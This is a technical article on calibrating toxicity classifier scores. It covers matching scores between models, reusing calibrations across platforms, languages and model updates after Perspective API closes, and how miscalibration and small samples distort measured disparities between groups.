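where $F(a)$ is the share of comments that score at or below $a$ on model A, and $G$ is the same function for model B. If 95% of comments score at or below 0.70 on A and 95% score at or below 0.45 on B, then 0.70 matches 0.45.

Matching scores by rank can make calibrated scores miscalibrated. Converting the weaker model's scores to the sharper model's scale would assign 0.90 to its top 80 comments, although only 45% of them are toxic. Linking the scores through labels would show that none of the weaker model's scores is equivalent to 0.90.

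Matching is even riskier when the two models have scored different comments. After Perspective closes, a team might have Perspective scores for comments from 2026 and a new model's scores for comments from 2027. If the team matches the two distributions, 2027 will look exactly as toxic as 2026, even if the comments became more or less toxic. To avoid this, both models need to score at least some of the same comments.

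Z-scores express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. Scores on A and B with the same z-score match, which gives

$$b=\mu_B+\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}(a-\mu_A)$$

A linear conversion matches scores that are the same number of standard deviations from each model's average. It uses the regression formula without the correlation, so converting a score from A to B and back returns the original score. Moses notes that this conversion comes close to quantile matching when the two distributions have similar shapes. The shapes often differ for toxicity scores, because most comments score near zero and models spread out the rest differently. If A has an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and B has an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, then 0.80 on A converts to 1.37 on B, which is above B's maximum of 1.

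Calculating z-scores separately for each platform also erases any difference in average toxicity between them, so a gardening forum and a forum full of threats would both average zero.

*Align Before You Combine* (2026) avoids this by taking the averages and standard deviations from an artificial reference set. Its method divides each relevant feature into ordered levels and builds every combination of them, so four features with five levels each give 625 reference cases. Every scoring program rates the cases, and the method uses the results to standardise that program's later scores:

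$$\hat s_j(x)=\frac{s_j(x)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the average and standard deviation of program $j$'s scores on the reference cases. They stay fixed, so a forum's average standardised score can rise if the forum becomes more toxic.

The paper tested the method on house prices, breast tumours and wine quality by averaging the standardised scores of four programs. This ranked items better than averaging the raw scores on all three datasets. On house prices, its rank correlation with the true values was 0.890, slightly below the 0.908 for ordinary z-scores, and on the other two datasets it did about as well as z-scores. These results concern the order of the combined scores, so they don't show that a standardised 1.5 from one program means the same as 1.5 from another.

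The method also assumes that raising any feature always moves the true quantity in the same direction. This is doubtful for toxicity, since adding a swear word can turn a remark into an insult or make it friendlier.

A reference set of real comments would avoid that assumption, but standardising would still hide differences between the models. If a rudeness model gives the reference comments a higher average score than a hate speech model does, subtracting each model's average treats a difference in what the models measure as a difference in scale. A model that barely separates the comments has a small standard deviation. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.05 turns a meaningless difference of 0.1 between two scores into a difference of two standard deviations.

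### Finding a substitute for Perspective

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, looked for a substitute for Perspective well before Jigsaw announced its closure. They were testing a way to make language models less toxic and wanted a classifier that wouldn't change during the work. They compared seven open classifiers with Perspective using Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of yes-or-no decisions agree beyond chance:

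$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the classifiers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given their flag rates. Kappa can't reach 1 if one classifier flags more texts than the other. The last column shows the highest kappa possible given each classifier's flag rate and Perspective's flag rate of 55.7%.

| Training data | Flag rate | Kappa with Perspective | Highest possible kappa |
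|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's three competitions | 41.2% | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| OLID, offensive language | 75.6% | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Collection of 13 datasets | 17.1% | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| hate_speech18 | 18.6% | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| MLMA, multilingual hate speech | 87.8% | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Davidson and colleagues | 37.5% | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Founta and colleagues, abusive tweets | 6.0% | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The best substitute was trained on Jigsaw's data. Its kappa of 0.66 means it agreed with Perspective on about 83% of the texts. The flag rates imply that Perspective alone flagged about 16% of the texts and the substitute alone only about 1%. Most of the disagreement therefore looks like a difference in threshold, and lowering the substitute's threshold might remove much of it.

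At its flag rate, the classifier trained on Davidson and colleagues' data could have reached a kappa of 0.65 with Perspective, but it reached only 0.09. Perspective flagged about 62% of the texts that this classifier flagged, not much more than the 56% expected if the classifier had picked texts at random. Changing the classifier's threshold is therefore unlikely to improve agreement much. The low agreement fits the fact that the classifier was trained to detect hate speech, while Perspective scores toxicity.

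Perspective flagged more than half of the texts in this comparison, a far larger share than it would flag in most comment sections. Kappa depends on how common the flags are, so these figures may not hold for ordinary comments.

Suau and colleagues used the Jigsaw-trained classifier to score language models before and after their intervention. The classifier didn't need to match Perspective for this comparison, because it scored both versions. But readers can't compare the resulting toxicity rates directly with older rates from Perspective.

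### The Perspective archive as a bridge

The archive that Hartmann and colleagues released lets a team build a conversion table for almost any newer model. It contains an identifier for each text and scores for toxicity and five other attributes. It doesn't include the texts, so the team first has to get them from the original datasets, some of which may have lost records. The team then scores the texts with the new model and finds, for example, which threshold flags as many of them as Perspective does at 0.7.

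The conversion may vary between populations, so the choice of datasets matters. Civil Comments makes up almost a third of the archive's records, and several other datasets consist of prompts for testing language models. A team that studies replies to politicians is better off looking for similar texts than pooling everything. Teams that still have access to Perspective can do better by scoring their own recent comments with both models before Perspective closes.

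Hartmann and colleagues collected the scores between 22 May and 28 August 2026. Perspective doesn't report which version of its model produced a score, so they recorded the time of each request. A table based on the archive therefore converts scores to Perspective's scale as it was that summer, which may differ from the scale used in a paper published in 2021.

The table would also carry over Perspective's errors. In the earlier example of a forum where 8% of comments are toxic, a comment with a Perspective score of 0.7 had a 0.17 probability of being toxic. If the new model is calibrated for that forum, converting its scores to Perspective's scale would turn a correct 0.17 into a misleading 0.7.

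A single table for all comments keeps the new model's ranking, so it mainly copies errors in how high or low Perspective's scores are overall. Separate tables for different groups or languages can also copy Perspective's biases. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A table made only from Hindi comments could therefore convert a high score from the new model into a low one. A team might accept that if it wants to reproduce Perspective's old results, but shouldn't if it wants to measure abuse in Hindi.

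Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only as a fixed reference for comparisons with the past. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers reported alongside them.

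## Does a calibration hold on another platform, in another language or after an update?

Labels are expensive, so a team that has fitted a calibration curve will want to reuse it. It might label comments from August and apply the curve for the rest of the year, or label comments on Reddit and apply the curve to YouTube. The new comments have scores but no labels, so to estimate how many are toxic, the team has to assume that some link between scores and labels is the same in the new comments as in the labeled ones. Wu and Resnick describe two such assumptions and show that they can give very different estimates for the same scores.

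### Two ways to reuse old labels

One assumption is that the calibration curve is stable, meaning that a comment with a given score is as likely to be toxic in the new data as in the old. The team can then run every new score through the old curve $f$ and average the results:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(s_i)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the base rate among the $N$ new comments, which researchers also call the prevalence of toxicity.

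The alternative is to assume that the score distributions are stable. Toxic comments in the new data then have the same spread of scores as toxic comments in the old data, and the same goes for harmless comments. Only the proportions of toxic and harmless comments can change. If $p_1(s)$ is the distribution of scores among toxic comments and $p_0(s)$ the distribution among harmless ones, the new scores as a whole follow

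$$g_{\text{new}}(s)=\pi_{\text{new}}\,p_1(s)+(1-\pi_{\text{new}})\,p_0(s)$$

The team can see the left side and knows $p_1$ and $p_0$ from the old data, so only the base rate is missing. A mixture model, the method Wu and Resnick use, tries many base rates and keeps the one that best reproduces the new distribution. A cruder version needs only averages. If toxic comments average $\mu_1$, harmless ones $\mu_0$ and the new comments $\bar s$, then

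$$\pi_{\text{new}}=\frac{\bar s-\mu_0}{\mu_1-\mu_0}$$

A team that oversampled high-scoring comments for labeling can't estimate $p_1$ directly from the labeled comments. It has to combine the curve with the scores of all the old comments: $p_1(s)=f(s)\,g_{\text{old}}(s)/\pi_{\text{old}}$.

An invented classifier with only two scores, high and low, shows how far apart the two estimates can be. These are the old data:

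| Score | Toxic | Harmless | Total | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 90 | 150 | 40% |
| Low | 40 | 810 | 850 | 4.7% |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

A month later, 25% of comments score high instead of 15%. If the calibration curve is stable, 40% of high-scoring comments and 4.7% of the rest are still toxic, so the new base rate is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 4.7% = 13.5%. If instead the score distributions for toxic and harmless comments are stable, 60% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones still score high. The base rate π then satisfies 0.25 = 0.60π + 0.10(1 − π), which gives 30%.

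We can't tell from the new scores which estimate is right. The two assumptions can both hold only if the base rate stayed the same. Stable distributions keep each score's likelihood ratio fixed, so by the earlier odds formula, a higher base rate raises the whole calibration curve. If 30% of the new comments are toxic, the chance that a high-scoring comment is toxic rises from 40% to 72%.

The stable-curve estimate dampens changes in the scores, and the stable-distribution estimate amplifies them. In the example, each additional percentage point of comments with high scores raises the stable-curve estimate by about a third of a point and the stable-distribution estimate by two points. The stable-curve estimate can't go below 4.7% or above 40%, whatever happens on the platform. The stable-distribution estimate reaches 0% when 10% of comments score high and 100% when 60% do.

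### Which assumption suits toxicity?

Wu and Resnick suggest asking whether the label causes the text or results from it. A product reviewer already has an opinion, which determines the words. If more buyers become unhappy, there will be more negative reviews, but they may read much like the old ones, so stable distributions are plausible. A stable curve is more plausible for whether other people find the review helpful, because they base that judgement on its words.

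Toxicity labels look more like the judgement of helpfulness, since readers react to what someone wrote. But even if readers always react to the same words in the same way, the calibration curve can change with the mix of comments. Suppose a classifier gives 0.6 both to swearing among friends, which raters call toxic 10% of the time, and to veiled insults, which they call toxic 70% of the time. If a news site has equal numbers of each, a comment that scores 0.6 there has a 40% chance of being called toxic. On a gaming forum with nine comments of friendly swearing for every veiled insult, the chance is 16%.

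Stable distributions can also be the better assumption for toxicity. Suppose a group of trolls posts twice as much as before, in the same style, and nobody else changes their behavior. The proportion of toxic comments rises, but toxic and harmless comments each look the same as before, so the old curve would underestimate the increase. The earlier conversion of a Perspective score of 0.7 into a probability of 0.17 also assumed stable distributions.

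### What happens when the assumption is wrong

To measure the error, Wu and Resnick simulated data with a known base rate. They generated 20,000 old items and 20,000 new ones, kept either the curve or the distributions fixed, and labeled up to 2,000 of the old items. They repeated the estimation 1,000 times with different labeled samples. They used a strong classifier that separated the two classes well and a weak one that barely separated them.

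| What stayed fixed | Classifier | True rate, old data | True rate, new data | Estimate assuming a stable curve | Estimate assuming stable distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributions | Strong | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Distributions | Weak | 20.0% | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Curve | Strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Curve | Weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

Even the weak classifier gave nearly the right answer when the assumption was correct. When it was wrong, the strong classifier was off by 3 to 7 points and the weak one by 36 to 65.

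In the second row, the true rate tripled, but the stable-curve estimate rose by only about four points. The weak classifier's scores don't predict individual labels well, so its curve is fairly flat and even a large change in the scores hardly moves the average. In the last row, the scores rose a lot, but the true rate rose by just two points because the chance of a positive label on this classifier's curve only goes from about 27% at a score of 0 to 38% at a score of 1. The mixture model overestimated the rate because it attributed the higher scores to nearly every item being positive.

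The confidence interval around the 23.9% estimate ran from 22.6% to 25.7%, far below the true 60%. Such an interval accounts for random variation in the labeled sample but not for the possibility that the assumption is wrong. More labels from the old data would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong estimate.

A more accurate classifier is therefore useful even when a study only needs totals. In the previous section, the more accurate and less accurate models both counted toxic comments correctly on the data used to calibrate them. On new data, the more accurate model's estimate depends much less on which assumption the team picks.

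### Reddit, Twitter and YouTube

Wu and Resnick then tried both methods on real comments. They used the labeled news comments described earlier (1,144 from Reddit, 1,154 from Twitter and 1,162 from YouTube, all posted in August 2021) to estimate toxicity for every week of 2022. For each story, they took the same number of comments from each platform, so that a platform wouldn't look more toxic just because its users preferred to argue about divisive stories.

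The Perspective calibration curves, fitted separately for each platform, had similar shapes, but a score of 0.5 meant a higher probability of toxicity on YouTube than on Reddit or Twitter, even though the comments were about the same stories. A single curve for all three would have underestimated toxicity on YouTube and overestimated it on at least one of the other platforms.

They estimated that 7.75% of comments were toxic on Reddit, 9.39% on Twitter and 12.93% on YouTube. The order of Reddit and Twitter is uncertain because it depends on what is assumed to be stable. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter was more toxic than Reddit if the curves were assumed stable, but less toxic if the distributions were. This choice made a much larger difference than the sampling error, which was small.

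The drop in Perspective's scores in May 2022 gave Wu and Resnick an unplanned test of the two methods. With refitted curves, the stable-curve estimates barely moved at the changeover, but the mixture model's estimates fell sharply. Wu and Resnick take this as a reason to prefer the stable curve for toxicity. They recommend that other studies run a similar check by calibrating two independent classifiers on the same labels, applying both methods, and favouring the assumption under which the two classifiers' estimates agree.

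The check is useful, but it favours the stable curve because that method dampens every change. If two useless classifiers give every comment the old base rate, as model C does in the first section, their stable-curve estimates will always agree exactly, even if toxicity doubles. Agreement is stronger evidence when both classifiers are accurate and when they differ more than two versions of Perspective do.

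### When the model changes

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) examined how updates like the one in May 2022 had affected published results. In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models, whose published scores dated from 2020 or earlier. About 10,000 prompts that had scored above 0.5, the threshold for counting as toxic, no longer did, while 232 others newly did. The paper reports a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts, but its own counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

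RealToxicityPrompts included 25,000 full sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale. After rescoring, the top quarter contained only about 5,200 sentences and the bottom quarter 48,600.

Many of the changes were corrections. "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" went from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Are you developing an IoT product" from 0.78 to 0.02. A prompt about "consummate bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. The new version was better on these examples, but it also ranked the texts in a different order. No formula can convert the old scores into the new ones, because some texts that used to score about 0.8 belong near zero and others don't. Anyone who needs comparable scores has to score all the texts with the same version.

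HELM, a benchmark that compares language models on many tasks, scored each model's output when it added the model and didn't rescore it later. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which changed the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where 1st is the least toxic, although its share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had nearly the same share, so small changes moved them many places. The least toxic models mostly kept their ranks.

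If a paper scores its own method with a classifier's current version but copies its competitors' scores from an older paper, an update that lowers scores makes the new method look better by comparison. The paper introducing UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, copied its competitors' results in this way. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to its competitors than it had in the original paper. Its own main toxicity measure fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on rescoring, only months after publication.

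Mixing classifier versions within one study causes a subtler error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. If they rescore a model's outputs with a newer version but keep the prompts' published labels, the "toxic" group includes thousands of prompts like the one about the football club, which rarely lead to abuse. The model then looks safer than it would if one version had scored both prompts and outputs.

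The archive from Hartmann and colleagues includes RealToxicityPrompts, so researchers can compare the archived scores with the published ones to see how much Perspective's scores changed in about six years.

### When the language changes

A model's scores can also differ between languages for the same content, even without an update. Nogara and colleagues collected German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, machine-translated them into English and scored both versions with Perspective. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. In a random sample of 10,000 tweets, a threshold of 0.7 would have removed ten times as many in German as in translation.

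Machine translation might have softened the insults, so the researchers translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English. The German versions again scored higher. So did German summaries of Wikipedia articles, which are unlikely to contain much abuse in any language. The difference in scores between the Italian tweets and their English translations was close to zero.

Some German scores also recurred unusually often. In a separate sample of tweets from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, ten values, each identical to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of all scores. The researchers couldn't find any words or characters that explained this, and suspect a fault in the model.

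Nogara and colleagues' results show that German and English need different calibration curves. If a translation is about as toxic as the original, one shared curve would give the same remark a different probability in each language. The results don't show what probability a German score of 0.7 should have, because the study had no human labels. A separate German curve, fitted to labels from German speakers, could correct the scores on average, but tweets with the same score would still get the same probability.

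Indian English poses a harder problem because people in India often mix Hindi and English in one sentence. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the comparison between a Hindi insult scored 0.10 and its English equivalent scored 0.97. The rest of the sentence, "let it go!", was in English both times, so setting Perspective to the right language wouldn't necessarily have helped. The paper also found harmless sentences that scored too high. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, compared with 0.17 for "You are a Californian!"

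To find such words systematically, Ghosh and colleagues searched 73 million tweets from seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Mexico, for terms that were unusually common in the tweets Perspective scored as toxic in each country. They substituted each term for "person" in 33 template sentences, such as "I am going to the movies with a person", and grouped the terms by how they changed the score. Then they asked people in each country how offensive the terms were. In India, words like "muslim" and "feminist" raised the scores of many sentences, but raters found that group no more offensive than a group that had little effect on the scores. Other words, such as "presstitute", an insult for journalists, raised scores only slightly, although raters found them offensive.

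A separate curve for India can't fix this. Suppose 10,000 Indian comments score about 0.10, and 300 of them are toxic, mostly because of insults the model doesn't detect. The curve will map 0.10 to 3%, and the estimated total will be right. But each of those 300 comments gets the same 3% probability as the 9,700 harmless ones, so no useful threshold will separate them. If the insults become more common, the scores will hardly change, and the estimate will be too low.

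### How current services handle versions

OpenAI warns that rules based on its moderation scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model behind the name omni-moderation-latest. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes that dated version as available through the company's API, so researchers can cite a more precise name than "latest".

When OpenAI launched the model, it said in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that it had calibrated the scores to reflect how likely content is to match a category. A team still needs its own labels, because the scores can only be calibrated for the content and definitions OpenAI used. The 2026 document reports one accuracy figure per category, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores rank content, not how well they are calibrated. Its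 tests date from the model's release in September 2024, so they don't show how well the scores fit newer slang.

Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* gives a similar warning about recalibration, but Mistral puts what appears to be a year and month in each model's name, as in mistral-moderation-2603. Users can therefore see which version they are calling. Mistral deprecated the previous version, 2411, on 31 March 2026, about sixteen months after the date in its name, so researchers running a study for several years would probably have to switch versions at least once.

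Google Cloud's text moderation service lets users choose between two versions. According to Google Cloud's *Class ModelVersion (2.17.2)*, a request that doesn't name a version gets the first, and the second also returns severity scores for some categories. Relying on the default is risky because Google could change it, and naming the version takes one line of code.

Open-weight models such as Detoxify and Llama Guard are the safest choice when updates are a concern, because nobody else can change the files a team has downloaded. With guard models and general-purpose language models, though, the team also has to keep the prompt fixed, as the swapped answer letters in Hu's benchmark showed. Hartmann and colleagues note that researchers track versions of their prompts no more carefully than providers tracked versions of their models. They ask that anyone who judges toxicity with a language model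 publish the prompt and settings.

### A test for when to recalibrate

The easiest safeguard is to rescore a fixed control set of texts at regular intervals, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend for benchmarks. If a conventional classifier's scores for these texts change by more than rounding, the provider has changed the model. The control set should cover the whole range of scores and include slang, names and every language in the study, because an update may affect only some kinds of text.

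After a classifier is updated, a team can recalibrate it without immediately collecting new labels. People's judgements of the old comments don't depend on the classifier, so the team can run its labeled sample through the new version and refit the curve, as Wu and Resnick did. This works only if the team kept the text of the comments as well as their scores.

If scores on the control set haven't changed but scores on the platform have, the comments have changed. The team can then calculate both estimates described at the start of this section. It needs labels from the new data only if the estimates support different conclusions, as 13.5% and 30% do in the example.

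Wu and Resnick suggest labeling a second sample from the new data to see which properties were really stable. For the curve, the team can compare the number of toxic comments in that sample with the number the old curve predicts:

$$z=\frac{\sum_i y_i-\sum_i f(s_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i f(s_i)\,(1-f(s_i))}}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if raters call comment $i$ toxic and 0 if not. Suppose the old curve predicts 60 toxic comments among 300, and the denominator is 6. If raters find 81, z is 3.5, and the team should refit the curve. If they find 66, z is 1, which chance could easily explain. A z above about 2 or below about −2 is a warning, although the cut-off should be a little further from zero when the old curve was fitted to few labels. The team can choose comments by score without weighting them, because the prediction already accounts for the scores.

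The totals can match even if the curve is wrong, for instance when it is too low for comments with low scores and too high for the rest, so the team should repeat the comparison within a few score bands. With 300 labels, the test would also miss a true difference of 12 toxic comments, a fifth of the predicted total, about half the time, so a small z doesn't prove that the curve is right. If an error of that size would change the study's conclusion, the team needs a larger sample.

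| What changed | What the team should do | New labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version or prompt | Rescore the labeled sample and refit the curve | Not at first |
| Scores on the same platform | Compare the two estimates | If they lead to different conclusions |
| Nothing visible, but time has passed | Test the curve on a small new sample | Yes, a few hundred |
| Platform or language | Fit a new curve | Yes |
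| Rubric or group of raters | Relabel the sample and refit every model's curve | Yes |

The third row is easy to skip because nothing triggers an alert. If a harmless word becomes a slur, an unchanged model will give it the same low score as before, and the distribution of scores may look the same as it did last year. People will notice the change only by reading the comments.

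## How does miscalibration distort a measured disparity between groups?

Classifier errors can shrink a measured difference in toxicity between two groups of comments, reverse it, or create one where none exists. Researchers can sometimes compare the groups without knowing the exact amount of toxicity in either, because if a classifier scores everyone too high, the error may disappear when they subtract one group's figure from the other's.

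In an invented study of replies to politicians, 12% of replies to women and 8% of replies to men are toxic according to the reference labels, so the true disparity is 4 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. The researchers don't have these labels, only the toxicity scores.

### Comparing average scores

Let $\bar s_g$ be the average score in group $g$ and $\pi_g$ its base rate. The average calibration error, $b_g=\bar s_g-\pi_g$, is how far the scores are too high on average. Subtracting the men's average score (M) from the women's (W) gives

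$$\bar s_W-\bar s_M=(\pi_W-\pi_M)+(b_W-b_M)$$

The measured gap is the true gap plus the difference between the two groups' average errors. Equal errors cancel, and unequal ones don't:

| Error for women, in points | Error for men, in points | Average score, women | Average score, men | Measured gap, in points | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 8% | +4 | 1.50 |
| +5 | +5 | 17% | 13% | +4 | 1.31 |
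| +1 | +5 | 13% | 13% | 0 | 1.00 |
| +1 | +7 | 13% | 15% | −2 | 0.87 |

In the second row, the error cancels out of the difference but not the ratio, so a study that reports "women receive 31% more toxicity" would be wrong even though the classifier makes the same average error for both groups.

A classifier can be well calibrated over all comments and still distort the gap between groups. Suppose a small community writes 5% of the comments on a platform. The classifier scores the community's comments 9.5 points too high on average and everyone else's 0.5 points too low. The two errors cancel in the overall average, but the measured gap between the community and everyone else is off by 10 points.

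### Comparing flag rates

Most studies count the comments above a threshold instead of averaging the scores. The flag rate formula from the first section can be rearranged as

flag rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × base rate,

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, for women and men alike. Then suppose it wrongly flags 9% of harmless replies to men instead, perhaps because those replies contain more friendly swearing.

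| | Women | Men | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic by the reference labels | 12.0% | 8.0% | +4.0 |
| Flagged, with an FPR of 5% for both | 14.0% | 11.0% | +3.0 |
| Flagged, with an FPR of 9% for men | 14.0% | 14.7% | −0.7 |

If error rates are equal for men and women, the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3. If the false positive rate is 4 points higher for men, men seem to receive slightly more abuse than women.

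False positives have such a large effect because most replies are harmless. Raising the false-positive rate for men by one percentage point raises their flag rate by 0.92 points, while the same increase in the true-positive rate raises it by only 0.08. Even if the classifier caught every toxic reply to men, it would flag only 12.6% of all replies to men, still below the 14% for women. A validation study that measures only how much abuse the classifier catches in each group can therefore miss the false positives, which distort the comparison most.

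Yue and Vance prove a general version of this result in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, where they use it to study how toxicity changes over a conversation. To compare two groups, give each reply to a woman the weight $w_i=1/n_W$ and each reply to a man the weight $w_i=-1/n_M$, where $n_W$ and $n_M$ are the numbers of replies. Let $D$ be the true gap, $\hat D$ the gap in flag rates, and $Y_i$ equal 1 if the classifier flags reply $i$ and 0 if not. Then

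$$\hat D-D=(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}-1)\,D+\sum_{\text{harmless}}w_i\,(Y_i-\text{FPR})+\sum_{\text{toxic}}w_i\,(Y_i-\text{TPR})$$

TPR and FPR here are the rates for both groups together. The first term covers errors that have nothing to do with the group. It shrinks the gap but can't reverse it as long as the classifier flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones, and it is zero when there is no true gap. The second term measures how false positives differ between the groups:

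$$(1-\pi_W)(\text{FPR}_W-\text{FPR})-(1-\pi_M)(\text{FPR}_M-\text{FPR})$$

The third term does the same for true positives, using base rates instead of the shares of harmless comments. Only the second and third terms can create or reverse a gap. In the example, if both groups have the same number of replies, the first term subtracts 1.1 points from the true gap of 4 and the second subtracts another 3.6. The third term is zero, so the measured gap is −0.7 points.

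Agreement with human labels barely reflects the problem. Raising the false-positive rate for men from 5% to 9% reverses the disparity but lowers Cohen's kappa only from 0.68 to 0.61. Yue and Vance give a hypothetical example with no true trend, in which 10% of comments are toxic at every level of a reply thread. The classifier catches 80% of toxic comments at every level, but it also wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments at the top level, and this rate rises by one percentage point with each level below. Its kappa is 0.58, yet the measured toxicity rate rises by 0.9 percentage points per level.

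### Miscalibration that both groups share

A disparity can also change when a model is miscalibrated in exactly the same way for both groups. For models A and B from the section on mapping scores, a raw score of 0.5 meant a probability of 27% and 73% respectively. Suppose that both models rank the replies to politicians in the same order and that each model's calibration curve is the same for women and men. A threshold of 0.5 might then give:

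| | Women | Men | Difference, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by A (probability of at least 27%) | 20% | 16% | 4 | 1.25 |
| Flagged by B (probability of at least 73%) | 6% | 3% | 3 | 2.00 |
| Toxic by the reference labels | 12% | 8% | 4 | 1.50 |

Neither model is biased against either group, but the ratio between the groups is 1.25 with model A and 2 with model B, while the difference is 4 points with A and 3 points with B. Researchers who switch from A to B halfway through a study will see the disparity grow if they report ratios and shrink if they report differences.

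Using the same probability threshold for both models solves the problem of switching, because they then flag the same replies. But the disparity still depends on which threshold the researchers choose. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) construct a model that is perfectly calibrated for two groups and ranks people equally well in both. Depending on the threshold, it still selects far too many or too few people from one group, compared with that group's share of the true positives. A study that reports results at only one threshold could have found a different ratio at another.

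Averaging the scores removes the need for a threshold, but miscalibration shared by both groups can still distort the gap, because the groups may have different shares of comments in the range where the scores are wrong. Suppose that only 20% of the replies scored 0.5 are toxic, for women and men alike, and that all other scores are calibrated. If 10% of replies to women and 20% of replies to men score 0.5, the averages are 3 and 6 points too high. True toxicity rates of 12% for women and 8% for men would then be measured as 15% and 14%, reducing the gap from 4 points to 1.

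One calibration curve for all the replies would remove this error, since the same score corresponds to the same probability in both groups, but it can't remove an error that differs between groups at the same score.

### Calibrated overall, but not for each group?

Group calibration requires the scores to be right within every group:

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid \text{score}=s,\ \text{group}=g)=s$$

Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) distinguish two related requirements in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*. Multiaccuracy requires only that each group's average score match its base rate, which is enough to measure a gap in averages correctly. Multicalibration requires calibration at every score within each of many groups, which may overlap, such as comments about women and comments about Muslims.

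There is reason to expect toxicity classifiers to score harmless comments about some groups too high, because a model can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that 8.0% of all comments in Civil Comments are toxic, compared with 15.1% of those that mention men and 13.7% of those that mention women. Hateful comments make up a large part of what people write about some other groups.

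Surana (2026) looked for this problem in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* by training DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments and testing it on another 20,000. The expected calibration error (ECE) over the whole test set was very low, at 0.013, but it was higher for all eight identity groups than for comments that mentioned no identity. The last column below is calculated from Surana's figures.

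| Identity mentioned | Comments | ECE | ECE × √comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish | 83 | 0.144 | 1.31 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.096 | 1.09 |
| Black | 146 | 0.095 | 1.15 |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.071 | 1.12 |
| White | 276 | 0.087 | 1.45 |
| Christian | 474 | 0.042 | 0.91 |
| Male | 506 | 0.043 | 0.97 |
| Female | 566 | 0.039 | 0.93 |
| None | 18,217 | 0.010 | 1.34 |

Surana concludes that good overall calibration hid a fairness violation. But ECE falls almost steadily as the groups get larger, which suggests another explanation.

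### How small samples raise ECE

ECE averages the absolute gap between the score and the share of toxic comments in each bin, so chance errors in different bins can't cancel. If a perfectly calibrated model puts five comments in a bin, each with a 30% chance of being toxic, the toxic share can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. The gap is therefore at least 10 percentage points, and it averages 17. With 500 such comments, the average gap is about 1.6 points.

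Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated this effect with 200 examples and fifteen equal-width bins, the same binning that Surana used. ECE was large even though the simulated model had no calibration error. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models.

The sensitivity of expected calibration error (ECE) to sample size has also produced a false disparity in practice. In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023), Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues studied a model that detects skin cancer in photographs. Their data contained about twenty times as many light-skinned patients as dark-skinned ones, and ECE suggested that the model was worse calibrated for dark skin. When they cut the light-skinned sample to the same size, the difference disappeared. A smaller sample also makes a real difference harder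 to detect, so they repeated the test on synthetic data with known calibration and found the same bias.

If ECE were pure noise, it would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comments, so multiplying it by that square root would give roughly the same value for every group. In Surana's results, ECE varies about fifteenfold between groups, but this product (last column) only ranges from 0.91 to 1.45. Sample size could therefore explain most of the difference between the ECE of 0.144 for comments about Jewish people and 0.010 for comments without an identity.

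The product would still depend on how the scores are spread. As a rough guide, suppose a model is perfectly calibrated for a group in which 18% of comments are toxic, and that half the comments score in the lowest of fifteen bins while the rest are spread over the others. Noise alone would give a product of about 0.9. The products for the Christian, male and female groups are close to this, so their ECEs are weak evidence of miscalibration. The product for the white group is well above it, which makes some real miscalibration more likely there.

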